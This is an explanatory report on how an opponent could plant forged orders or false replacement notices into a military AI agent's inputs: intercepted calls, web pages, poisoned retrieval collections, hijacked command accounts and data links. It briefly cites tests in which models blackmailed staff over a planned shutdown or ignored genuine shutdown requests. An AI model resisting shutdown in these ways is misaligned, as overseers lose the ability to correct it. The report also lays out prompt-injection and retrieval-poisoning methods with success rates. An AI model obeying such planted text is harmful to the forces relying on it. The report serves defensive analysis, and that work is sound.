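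Getting a forged message from the recorder into an agent's context is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads one recorded call in 1,000. If a forged order succeeds once in 500 readings, the rate for the most resistant model, an opponent would need about 350,000 independent calls for an even chance of success. If the opponent planted a false report instead, and the agent believed it half the time, about 1,400 calls would be enough.

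In practice, though, a brigade planning to cross a river will search for talk about that river, and an opponent who guesses this can have far better odds than one in 1,000 of getting a forged call selected. AI also makes selection less of an obstacle, because software can transcribe calls that no linguist would have had time to hear. Sayedoff recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, his colleagues imagined agents reading all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes. They were a long way from achieving it, but if a force did, its agents would read every forged call it intercepted.

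A speaker who plants a false message will seldom know whether an agent has read it. Ukraine's military intelligence publishes some of the calls it intercepts, including one on 2 February 2026 about Russian civilians' fear and disappointment, according to ArmyInform's *They've Been Stuck at Vovchansk, With All Our 'Nanotechnologies'* (2026). Publication confirms that someone recorded the call, but not that a model processed it. The speaker can learn more if he mentions tanks in an empty field and a drone soon appears over it. The flight protects the Ukrainians by letting them check his claim, but he can also infer from it that they heard him and adjust his next lie.

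A radio call also suits a false notice about the agent's replacement better than a notebook does, because the call can arrive within minutes, well before the shutdown time it mentions. A human analyst who read that Russian officers were discussing the brigade's software plans would probably report a leak, but an agent summarising intercepts overnight might list the discussion as one item among thirty.

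## Can open-source intelligence feeds carry a forged message?

The post from a local messaging channel was the easiest part of the bridge report to forge, because it needed only an account. Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can obtain, such as news, social media posts, public records and commercial satellite pictures. An opponent can add to this material from anywhere, as often as they like. Researchers have found thousands of web pages that contain instructions for AI systems. Most are crude, and none of the reports discussed below links any of them to a state or to an attack on armed forces.

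Getting an agent to trust a public page is harder. Brigades don't send battle orders through public pages, so a forged order looks out of place there. Public pages do carry news that the Pentagon is cancelling a software programme, so a forged decommissioning notice is more plausible.

False news in general is a much larger problem than forged messages in these feeds. An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which government AI confirms a ceasefire violation that never happened, and reports that one Russian disinformation network produced more than six million articles in a year. Those articles could mislead a human analyst just as well, whereas a forged order, or a forged notice that the agent will be replaced, is written to change how the agent itself behaves.

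### Browsing, bought feeds and stored collections

An agent may browse the web while it works and read whatever a search returns. GenAI.mil's version of Gemini does something close to this when it checks answers against cached Google results. A headquarters may also buy a feed from a company that gathers posts, articles or ship positions and delivers them in a fixed format. Or the headquarters may keep a stored collection, which the agent searches whenever someone asks a question. The Pentagon's announcements don't show how much its agents read from each source, so this comparison is based on how such systems generally work.

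| Route | What an opponent can put there | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | A whole page of his own, including text that browsers do not display, or a comment on someone else's page | Until he or the site's owner removes it |
| Bought feed | Only the kinds of post, article or record that the supplier collects | In the customer's copy, until someone deletes it there |
| Stored collection | Anything that staff or software copy in, including pages and feed items | For years, if nobody clears it out |

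Live browsing gives the forger a sign that his message arrived, which a planted notebook or a radio call rarely does. Website owners can see who visits, and some already plant instructions that make an AI visitor reveal itself. If the agent reads a cached copy instead, the forger loses most of this feedback, because he sees only the search company's software collecting the page.

A stored copy of a web page can preserve a planted instruction after it has disappeared from the live page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages, most of them collected in October 2025, for instructions aimed at AI systems. When they reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a job listing had closed. An agent browsing in January would have missed those instructions,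 but one reading copies made in October would still encounter them.

### What researchers have found on live pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known phrasings and checked the matches with software and manual review. They confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They found about 2,000 more through two search services for internet-connected machines. In April 2026, Google reported on a similar search of archives that each hold two to three billion pages. It published no total, but found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

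Both searches were for familiar wording in an archive that leaves out most social media. They would probably have missed a post like the one in the bridge report, or a false news story that contained no command.

Of the 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed from all their sources, only 13 were meant to steal information. The most common aim was to disrupt the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense, which accounted for 8,894. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal data or copyright, 3,096 to expose AI visitors, and 1,521 to promote a product, person or page. Some had more than one aim. The intended readers were data collectors, search engines, customer-support and recruitment systems, and agents that carry out tasks for a user. The researchers identified no military category.

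Security companies describe the same activity in more alarming terms. Palo Alto Networks writes that attackers have "actively weaponized" the technique, and documents 12 cases and 22 ways of building or hiding the text. In one case, a scam advertisement contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. The advertisement was for consumer "military glasses", the closest any of the cases comes to a military subject. The attackers' most common aim in the company's data was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

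*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April 2026 report for the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten live pages. One tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the visible part of another contains a command to delete files. The PayPal site also appears in Palo Alto Networks' list, so the two sets of cases overlap. Both companies sell protection against such pages, and neither identifies an agent in real use that carried out the instructions.

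Google judged that sophistication was low and that most authors were individuals experimenting or playing pranks. The academic count supports this. In it, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and 99% openly tell the model to abandon its task, the sort of command developers train models to refuse.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with the pages supplied in four formats. On plain text, small models followed the instructions in 8% of runs, and larger and commercial models in 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all the models, the rate fell from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% when the model received the page's underlying code, though part of that fall came from models failing on the longer input rather than ignoring the instruction. Even so, the code can show that a passage was hidden from human readers,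 so a headquarters that stores web pages as plain text loses a useful warning sign.

Criminals have begun to write more persuasive text. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes fake software documentation claiming that a missing $3 licence was causing an error. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. Four made the payment, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers disguised the payment as a routine step in the agent's existing task, much as the "Friendly Fire" attack disguised its malicious program.

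In Zscaler's other case, a fake site posed as the official site of a cryptocurrency service. None of the 26 models trusted the fake when they were also given the genuine site for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it appeared alone.

These reports include no state cases, but that is weak evidence that states are uninterested. A state that wanted to mislead a military agent would have little reason to reuse a well-known phrase, and it might not publish its text until it needed it. SentinelLABS had already linked a group aligned with North Korea to malware containing false messages for AI analysts.

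### Planting text in a searched collection

A stored collection may hold millions of texts, of which the agent reads only a handful for each question. In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation, software converts the question $Q$ and every stored text $T$ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It scores each text by how closely the two lists match, for instance with

$$S(Q,T)=f_Q(Q)\cdot f_T(T),$$

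where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the models that do the converting. The $k$ texts with the highest scores go into the agent's context. A planted text therefore has to rank in the top $k$ for a question that somebody actually asks, and then has to persuade the model.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that both were possible with very little text. For each of 100 factual questions in each collection, the researchers chose a wrong answer and planted five short passages supporting it. The passages repeated the question so that they would rank highly in the search, which returned five texts to the model, Google's PaLM 2. The attacker could not see the collection or query the model. For comparison, the researchers also planted passages that simply commanded the model to give the wrong answer.

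| Size of collection | Planted facts that the search returned | Wrong answer from facts | Planted commands that the search returned | Wrong answer from commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 96% | 97% | 73% | 62% |
| 5.2 million | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| 8.8 million | 89% | 91% | 75% | 71% |

Much of the advantage of false facts over commands in these figures came from the search. In the 5.2-million collection, where nearly all the passages of both kinds reached the model, the gap was only six points. But PaLM 2 is long out of date, and developers have since trained models to resist commands in documents, so the advantage of false facts has probably grown.

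The test also favoured the attacker because he planted five passages and the search returned five, so the model saw almost nothing else. When Zou and colleagues had the search return more than five texts, genuine ones joined the planted ones and the attack succeeded less often. The brigade's agent, which retrieved the bridge report along with thirty others, would have more to compare. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted text can also do harm without persuading anyone, because it may push genuine evidence out of the top results.

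Later attacks need less text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *SilentRetrieval* (2026) both limit the attacker to one passage per question. In *SilentRetrieval*, with a collection of 361,000 passages, the planted passage reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions and changed the answer for 57.5%. With a collection of 8.8 million, it reached the top ten for 81.3% and changed the answer for 54.8%. In both cases, a planted passage that reached the top ten therefore changed the answer about two-thirds of the time. In a sampled test based on a collection of 21 million passages, it reached the top ten 74.2% of the time.

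Combining checks on the search and on the answer considerably reduced the attack's success rate, to 25.6%, but increased the delay sixfold. The strongest version reduced the success rate to 21.3%. When the attack was adapted to one of the defences, it recovered a little of its lost search ranking.

Other evidence suggests that attacks on many working systems would succeed less often than these rates imply. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a replication of the PoisonedRAG attack in which the success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. That is hard to reconcile with the original results, which came from collections of millions. One possible explanation is that total size matters less than the number of genuine documents that answer the same question. A brigade would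 have dozens of reports on a crossing it watches every day, but perhaps only one on a minor road.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) identifies another weakness in the earlier tests. Most of them stored each document whole and ranked it once, but modern systems usually split documents into chunks and re-rank the best candidates with a second model. A document that scores well as a whole may no longer rank highly after both steps.

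All these attackers also knew which question they were targeting. An opponent can guess that the brigade will ask about river crossings, but not how a planner will phrase the question or which crossing she will name.

### A cancelled programme in the news

A headquarters can tell its agent never to take direction from the web and lose very little. A few exceptions are needed because some genuine administrative orders are public, including the Marine Corps order that introduced ODIN. The agent could take those from the service's official site, which a forger would have to break into or imitate convincingly. The agent would still break the rule occasionally, and an opponent can plant thousands of instructions on the web.

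The Pentagon's order to remove Claude was public news in the spring of 2026, so a forged article announcing the end of another military AI product would look familiar. It could name the real product and contractor. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack in which the planted document is written as an update to existing knowledge instead of an instruction. News of a replacement fits that form naturally, and the agent might dismiss older documents that contradict it as out of date.

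The forger's main difficulty is getting an agent to read the article. A search for activity at a river crossing is unlikely to return an article about software contracts. He could add the news to a report about the crossing, but it would look odd there, and splitting the report into chunks might separate the two. The article is more likely to reach agents that follow technology news or prepare procurement papers, or those that scan incoming material continuously, as Agent Network is meant to do.

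Even a plausible article would be a weaker trigger than the emails in Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which colleagues discussed a shutdown planned for later that day. A news report would be more likely to describe a contract ending in some months. If it claimed that a particular headquarters would switch off its agent tonight, that would raise the question of how the journalist knew.

No model trusted Zscaler's fake site when the genuine one was available, which suggests a simple precaution. A headquarters could keep a dated statement of which systems it plans to retire and give it to the agent whenever a search returns news about that agent.

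## Can an opponent pass as the agent's own chain of command?

A headquarters can tell its agent never to take direction from captured papers, intercepts or web pages, but it can't extend that rule to messages from its own side, because the agent is there to help carry out its side's orders. An opponent who can send a message in a superior's name has a large advantage, because the agent expects orders on that channel and genuine news of its replacement would come the same way.

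Armed forces have long experience keeping impostors off their networks, and their defences are hard to get past. But a language model can't apply most of those defences by itself, and several stop working once the opponent has a genuine radio or account.

### Codes, keys and templates

The simplest defence is to ask the caller a question that only a friendly station can answer. *Operating Through Radio Jamming and Deception*, an old U.S. Army training course, teaches a version called challenge and reply. Both stations hold the same printed table. One operator reads out two letters, and the other answers with the letter the table gives for them. In the course's example, the challenge "Charlie X-ray" calls for the reply "India". The station receiving the call always challenges first, since the caller might be an impostor. Another U.S. Army course gives the caller 15 seconds to reply before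 the operator issues a new challenge, presumably so that an impostor has no time to get the answer elsewhere.

When the receiving station can't reply, for instance because its headquarters has imposed radio silence, the sender reads out the next unused code from a list that both sides hold. The course warns against reusing codes, so an enemy who records one gains little by playing it back.

The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) requires authentication on any radio without a secure device, because the enemy has specialists whose only job is to pose as friendly stations to get onto a network. The occasions it lists for authentication include an order to move, shift fire or change frequency, an instruction to go silent, and the cancellation of a message when the other station can't recognise the sender. An order for an AI agent to stop work is much like the last two.

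An older U.S. Army regulation allows the equipment to do this checking on an encrypted network. Only a radio with the current key can send traffic that the others can decode. But every radio on the network may share that key, so anyone holding one of them can pass the check. The 2020 manual includes an appendix on recovering a network after its keys have been compromised.

A digital signature ties a written message to one sender. The sender's software combines the message $m$ with a private key to produce a number, $s=\mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},m)$. Anyone with the matching public key can check that $s$ fits $m$, and the check fails if someone changes even one character of the message. A valid signature can't show that the private key's owner was the person who used it.

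Standard formats also help expose forgeries. The 2020 manual recommends a standard vocabulary and voice templates, mainly to keep transmissions short, but an operator who has heard many requests in the same sequence will also notice one that departs from it. This catches careless forgers but is less useful against someone with a few captured examples and a language model, which can fill in a template without mistakes.

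Formats also offer the least protection when time is short. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a manual on electromagnetic warfare, explains how to cancel an airborne jamming mission with less than an hour to go. Staff pass the word by the fastest means they have, such as internet relay chat or voice, and send the official form afterwards. According to the manual, short-notice cancellations in general may have to bypass the normal chain of command. This can spare aircrew a needless takeoff, but an agent monitoring the chat would see a genuine cancellation as one line of text, with the form still to come, and a forged cancellation would look the same.

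### Imitative deception

U.S. Army doctrine also covers sending false orders to an enemy's forces. It distinguishes three kinds of electromagnetic deception. Simulative deception makes a force appear to have units or equipment it lacks, as the Allies did with their invented armies before Normandy. Manipulative deception puts misleading signals on a force's own networks, like the false report about Midway's water plant. Imitative deception "mimics threat emissions with the intent to mislead them". The manual gives the example of entering the enemy's radio nets, using the enemy's call signs and procedures, and "giving threat commanders instructions to initiate actions that are advantageous to friendly forces". Such instructions might send a unit to the wrong place, direct ordnance at the wrong target or delay an attack.

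An older U.S. Army course defined imitative deception more broadly, as "intrusion into the communications channels of an enemy". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.1* removed "imitative electromagnetic deception" from the joint dictionary, but the Army's 2023 manual still uses the term.

According to the manual, the technique requires equipment that convincingly duplicates the enemy's emissions. It also puts the deceiver's own intelligence collection at risk, because an enemy who recognises the trick knows that someone has been studying his networks and can change them. For that reason, a higher headquarters normally has to approve it. An opponent with the same concerns would save a forged order for an occasion that justified losing access to the networks.

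The first limit matters less against an AI agent. A human operator may notice the wrong accent, an odd pause or a signal from the wrong direction. The agent receives text, so the forger only has to imitate the text and any records the system keeps of where it came from.

### The England Game

The best-known case of a whole service taking orders and requests from its enemy began with a captured radio operator. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that sent agents and weapons to resistance groups in occupied Europe, dropped a Dutch operator named Huub Lauwers into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested him four months later, on 6 March 1942. On 15 March, he used his radio to call London from a German police headquarters near The Hague.

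Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of the memoir by the German intelligence officer Hermann Giskes, reports that the Germans were ready to jam the signal if Lauwers departed from their text. He kept to the text but left out the deliberate errors he was supposed to include. By his own account, his British instructions required him to garble every 16th letter, and London would know from a message without those errors that the Germans had caught him.

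London accepted it, although Lauwers went on leaving out his checks and even worked the letters CAU and GHT into the beginnings and ends of messages. SOE sent the agents and supplies that the messages asked for, and German reception parties met them. The Germans then used the new arrivals' radios too. They called the operation the Englandspiel, or England Game. By the time it ended in April 1944, they had captured 54 agents, of whom four survived.

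SOE's head of codes, Leo Marks, later said he had worked out what was happening. Operators in hiding made encoding mistakes, but the Dutch traffic had none. When a British operator signed off with "HH", as German operators did for "Heil Hitler", the operator at the other end returned it at once. Marks also sent a message so badly garbled that he thought only a trained codebreaker could read it, and he received an answer. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but months passed before anyone acted. Much of this comes from Marks's own account, which shows him in a good light.

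In an article on the affair, van der Mandele notes that other parts of SOE, like the Dutch section, missed signs that the Germans were operating captured radios. He suggests that psychologists would call the cause tunnel vision, a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought.

The checks were themselves vulnerable, because an operator who knew a colleague's check could reveal it. Notes in the CIA's *Schreieder, Joseph* file compare Giskes's memoir with that of Joseph Schreieder, his counterpart in the German security service. According to Schreieder, an operator captured before the main operation began had disclosed another operator's code and security check. The two memoirs disagree about that man's case, so the detail is uncertain.

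In late 1943, two captured agents escaped and reached London by way of Switzerland and Spain. Giskes had anticipated this and radioed a warning, in another agent's name, that the pair had gone over to the Germans. Relying on that message, the British locked the two men up until after the Normandy landings. The men could have revealed that the Germans controlled the channel it came through.

The authentication itself had worked. By Lauwers's account, the first message already lacked the agreed errors, and London only had to act on their absence. People there overrode the check, probably in part because the errors could be missing for innocent reasons, such as a frightened operator forgetting them.

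A modern headquarters will face the same temptation. If it receives 10,000 genuine messages a day and 1% fail their signature check because of an expired certificate or a misconfigured server, staff will see 100 false alarms a day. Staff who have learned to click past those will probably click past a single enemy forgery too. An agent with permission to weigh a failed check against a plausible explanation could reach London's conclusion in a second. Reducing false alarms may therefore protect a headquarters more than a stronger code would.

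### What a model can check for itself

A program that runs a language model sends it a list of messages. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the parts of each message include its content and a role, which can be "platform", "developer", "user", "assistant" or "tool". The program assigns the role, so whoever wrote the message controls only the content.

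If an agent retrieves an email headed "From: Commander, 3rd Brigade", the role will normally be "tool", and the heading, the commander's rank, his signature block and the order's reference number will all be part of the content. A forger can type all of these, as well as a line stating that the message has passed its signature check.

A model may still notice that an order uses the wrong name for a unit, contradicts the order before it, or comes from an officer who has no reason to send it. These clues are valuable, as they were to Marks, because they give a reason for suspicion. Their absence does not show that a message is genuine, since a competent enemy may have written it.

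The model cannot check a digital signature just by reading it. The check requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers and an exact copy of the original message, which the model may never receive if other software has reformatted the text. An ordinary program can do the check in a fraction of a second, but the result has to reach the model in a form that text cannot imitate, such as a field that only the program can fill in. If the program only adds "verified" to the top of the document, a forger can add the same word.

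Even a proper field is a label that the model has learned to respect, so it makes errors less likely without ruling them out. Giving the model a way to verify messages can make a large difference. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 stopped ignoring genuine shutdown requests once it could check their signatures.

A headquarters could also tell its agent that staff don't need its cooperation to switch it off, because they can stop the program that runs it. A genuine shutdown message would therefore mostly be about what the agent should do beforehand, such as finishing a task or handing over files. An unverified message meant only to make the agent stop itself deserves more suspicion than one asking it to prepare a handover.

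### Four ways into the channel

An opponent can put words into the chain of command's mouth in several ways, and checking the sender stops only some of them.

| Route | What the opponent needs | Result of a check on the sender |
|---|---|---|
| An outside message with a false sender | An address that the network accepts mail from | Fails, if the system makes the check |
| A hijacked genuine account | A stolen password, key or radio, or a person under coercion | Passes |
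| A genuine message that quotes forged text | Someone on the staff who forwards or attaches it | Passes, though only for the person who forwarded it |
| A message from a deceived agent | A forgery that an earlier agent has already believed | Passes, because the agent really sent it |

The best-documented case of the first kind is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers at the company Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could obtain confidential company data by sending an employee one email, without using a false name. The employee did not have to open a link, but she did have to ask Copilot a question later that led it to retrieve the email along with her own documents. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and included the data in its answer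 in a way that sent it to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Security published it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit, which is fair in that it worked on a widely used product, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

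The email's sender was a stranger and did not need to hide it. The email worked because Copilot put the stranger's text in the same context as the company's own documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside content with tags and telling the model to treat anything between them as having no authority. This is a sound partial defense, provided the program prevents incoming text from containing the tags. A closed military network may accept no outside mail, but unclassified networks have to accept it from contractors and suppliers.

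A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request that sent the data out came from the service's own servers, so the victim's computers and network might have kept no trace of it. A headquarters that buys its agent as a hosted service could miss such an attack if it checked only its own logs. This flaw was also fixed in 2025, and there was no sign of a campaign against real victims.

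A hijacked account is harder to get but far more useful. The forged order arrives with a valid signature, on the right network, from the account that normally sends such orders. The forger can also read the owner's earlier messages and copy their style. If the agent asks for confirmation, the forger receives the question and answers it, just as the Germans answered London. An agent or officer who doubts a message has to check it through a different channel, preferably one that reaches the supposed sender in person.

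An opponent who uses quoted text doesn't need to break into anything. An officer receives the opponent's document, believes it, and forwards it with a note asking the agent to do what it says. The officer's signature on the email covers both the note and the quoted document, but it shows only that he sent them. The bridge report was a harmless version of this, since the sergeant really did file it and the enemy wrote part of it. If the officer has told the agent to follow the document, the agent can't solve the problem by refusing all quoted instructions, and would need to know who wrote the document.

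A message from another agent adds a further problem, because each agent rewrites what it reads. The first agent in the bridge example turned an enemy notebook page into a summary under the brigade's own name. If each agent in a chain kept the note of a statement's origin 90% of the time (an invented figure), the note would survive five handovers only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), while the statement itself might survive all five. Three agents that had read the same forged report could also look like three separate sources that agreed.

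How much authority a relayed message carries depends on how the developer has connected the agents. If the program delivers the first agent's output as a tool result, the second agent has been trained to treat it as information. If the program delivers it as a user message, a deceived first agent can give orders to the second. Links between machines that carry only position reports or sensor readings, with no free text, raise similar questions of trust.

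### The developers' chain of command

OpenAI uses the phrase "chain of command" for its own ranking of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each has a level of authority that decides which one prevails in a conflict. Under the 2024 edition of the Model Spec, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a model had to assume by default that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs were untrusted, and treat any instructions in them as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the next version, describes the same default as ignoring untrusted data.

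A claim of authority inside a document should not give the document any authority. This is the right default against impersonators, but OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions to follow doesn't match military rank. A private typing into the chat window is the user, so his instructions outrank a general's order that arrives as an attachment, which counts as untrusted data. The developer or the user has to tell the model when to follow the general's orders, and someone other than the model has to confirm that the general sent them.

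The ranking gives little protection if the opponent takes over the user's account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs the model to obey users and developers except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. An order to drop a river crossing from a watch list doesn't seem to fit any of them. The commentary on version 2.0 adds that when two instructions have the same rank and are equally explicit, the later one prevails. This lets a planner change her mind, but it also lets a hijacker who writes after her cancel her instructions.

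Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* divides authority in a similar way, naming Claude's principals as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The Decoder describes principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. An enemy is none of these, whatever rank he claims. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules than on the model understanding its situation well enough to work out what the rules should be. That could help with a forged order that no rule anticipated, since the model might check whether division would have a reason to want the crossing ignored. It could also hurt, because that understanding comes largely from the text that the forger is trying to influence.

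Models don't reliably treat claimed authority as these documents intend. Dong and colleagues tested an untrusted memo that appealed to official procedure, and Biyani and colleagues planted a halt message that appealed to a human overseer. Each changed the behavior of some current models but not others, though neither experiment used military orders.

### Hard to enter, easy to exploit

Few people can get into a brigade's message system, but an order sent from there is very likely to be read and followed. In terms of the five conditions, this is the reverse of the usual difficulty, since anyone can put a forged order on a web page, but the agent will almost always ignore it.

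Suppose an agent obeyed a well-written order from a hijacked account nine times in ten (an invented figure) and an order planted in other material once in 500 (the rate for the most resistant model). Other things being equal, a single attempt to hijack the account and send an order would be more likely to work than a single planted order if the opponent's chance of breaking in exceeded about one in 450 ($0.002/0.9$). A state intelligence service might well have a better chance than that. But it could also plant thousands of web pages, whereas a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

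A forged notice of replacement is most believable when it comes from a hijacked account. An opponent with such an account could reproduce the internal emails in Anthropic's blackmail tests more closely than one using a notebook, a radio or a website. After the Pentagon's order to purge Claude, a message announcing the end of an AI system would not be unusual. The opponent could also send it at night, when the officer named as the sender is asleep.

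A forger with access to a brigade's orders can also use it to gather intelligence, such as where the brigade will cross a river. He would lose that access if a strange message led the staff to change their passwords, so he would send a forged order only if he wanted the agent's reaction more than he wanted to keep reading. That is most likely in the last hours before an attack.

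## Can an opponent write into a data link or a trusted machine feed?

Much of what a military agent reads has no human author. In the bridge report, a navigation device filled in the time and position, and similar data reaches a headquarters all day from drones, radars and vehicles. An opponent who wants to forge this data in transit has to write to the link that carries it, which is much harder than listening. He will usually fail against a well-protected radio or satellite link. Feeding false signals to a sensor is easier, but a sensor reading can't contain a sentence. His best chance of delivering a forged order or notice is probably through the software around the agent, meaning its tools, written procedures and stored notes.

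### The drone videos of 2009

In December 2008 US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained video from American Predator drones. They found more on other laptops the following July, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. The militants used programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95, as IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports. SkyGrabber's developer said he made it to pick up music, films and other files that people were downloading.

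The drones sent their video unencrypted, so a militant needed only a receiver and the right program to watch it. To steer an aircraft, he would also have needed a transmitter, knowledge of the command format and a way past any protection on the command link. *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds* (Mark, 2009) reports that military officials said they had no proof that anyone had altered a flight or disrupted a mission. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) also distinguishes downloading video from hacking in its headline.

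The case does little to show that opponents can write to military links, but it is good evidence that a known weakness can go unfixed for years. The military had known about the unencrypted video for more than a decade and had assumed that adversaries couldn't exploit it. Adding encryption was also awkward because the system was old and several components between the drone and the ground had to be upgraded, as AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) explains. An agent that draws on both old and new equipment may receive protected and unprotected data together, with nothing in its context to tell them apart.

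### Writing to a radio link

The military term for writing to someone else's link is electromagnetic intrusion. The U.S. Army field manual *FM 3-12* (2021) defines it as "the intentional insertion of electromagnetic energy into transmission paths in any manner", with the aim of deceiving operators or causing confusion. One of its examples is posing as an enemy's higher headquarters by radio, which is much the same as imitative deception. Another is a signal that confuses the neural network in an aircraft's flight control system, so the doctrine already treats AI as a possible target. However, that network steers an aircraft and does not process text, and the manual cites no case of either attack.

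Encryption, one of two protections that make intrusion difficult, scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. By itself, it doesn't prove who sent the message or that nobody changed it. With some ciphers, changing one bit of the scrambled message changes the same bit of the decrypted one, so an attacker who knows where a number is in the message can alter it without the key.

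Message authentication closes this gap. It works much like a digital signature, except that both ends share one secret key $k$. The sender's equipment uses the key to compute a short tag from the message $m$,

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}(k,m),$$

and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can only guess, and with a 64-bit tag each guess has a chance of one in $2^{64}$, or about one in 18 billion billion. The tag should also cover a counter or the time of sending, to expose replayed messages.

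A captured radio with a current key passes these checks, just as a stolen account does. The checks also don't prevent jamming. An opponent who can't forge a report that a crossing is empty may still be able to block reports that it is full. An agent that takes silence to mean "no change" would then wrongly conclude that the crossing is still empty.

A modern authenticated link is one of the least promising routes to an agent for an outsider without keys. Older equipment, commercial drones and unencrypted voice radio are more promising, and so is any link where a unit has switched off protection to get a connection working.

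### What fits in a message

An opponent who can write to a data link may still be unable to fit a forged order or notice into its message format. Link 16, which NATO aircraft, ships and ground units use to share what they have detected, builds its fixed-format messages from 70-bit blocks. Each block is the size of ten letters of ordinary text, and the format divides it into coded fields. A six-bit field, for example, can only select one of 64 listed values.

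Before a language model can use such a message, a program has to turn the codes into words, perhaps "hostile, vehicle, moving east". The forger can choose among the listed values but can't add a sentence. Some codes are orders, such as an instruction to an aircraft to break off an attack. A forged order could be dangerous, because an agent would have good reason to treat it as genuine. But there is no code for telling an agent to leave a river crossing out of its summary, or that a newer model will replace it at midnight.

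| What the link carries | Room for a forged order to the agent | Room for a false notice of its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Coded fields | Only an order that the format already lists | None |
| Sensor and navigation readings | None | None |
| Chat and free-text remarks | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | Yes, wherever they record text from outside | Yes, in the same places |
| File transfers | Yes | Yes |

The inputs in the first two rows usually come with free text. A position report may have a remarks box, and the operators at each end of a link often have a chat window open beside it. Feeds that look purely mechanical can also contain words that somebody typed. Merchant ships broadcast their positions over AIS, an open system that doesn't authenticate the sender, and the crew can enter up to 20 characters each for the ship's name and destination.

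Many logs record what a visitor sent, including the username in a failed login. Someone whose login fails may therefore still put text in the logs, and an agent that searches them for intruders will read it. This channel is easy to overlook because a computer writes the logs.

A developer can close some of these gaps with little work. If an agent needs only positions, the program can pass on the coordinates and drop the remarks. The staff then lose whatever a soldier added in her own words, which is sometimes the most useful part of the report.

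### False readings from honest equipment

An opponent can deceive a sensor without tampering with the data link. The U.S. Army notes that false inputs can enter through the sensors themselves or through networks such as voice radio and data links. Authentication protects only the network, so if a radar detects a decoy, the link will deliver the false detection with a valid authentication tag.

Satellite navigation is vulnerable in this way. A receiver works out its position from exactly when signals arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny errors in timing become large errors in position. An opponent can imitate the open civilian signals. Military signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate, but an opponent may be able to receive genuine ones and rebroadcast them slightly late. The Army uses the term "meaconing" for rebroadcasting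 navigation signals to cause confusion.

If an opponent shifts the patrol's reported position by two kilometres, the patrol leader's words are still accurate, but her report now puts the trucks at the wrong crossing. The brigade's agent then gives the planner a false answer without having obeyed a forged order.

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data among the ways to make military AI misidentify a target. They imagine a system that combines intercepts, satellite pictures and social media posts into a ranked target list, then suggests strikes using whichever aircraft are in position. A false reading could change the ranking or the choice of aircraft before an officer sees either. They say researchers have observed the failures on their list in experiments with frontier models and that these failures could plausibly affect military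 systems, but they describe no case from the field.

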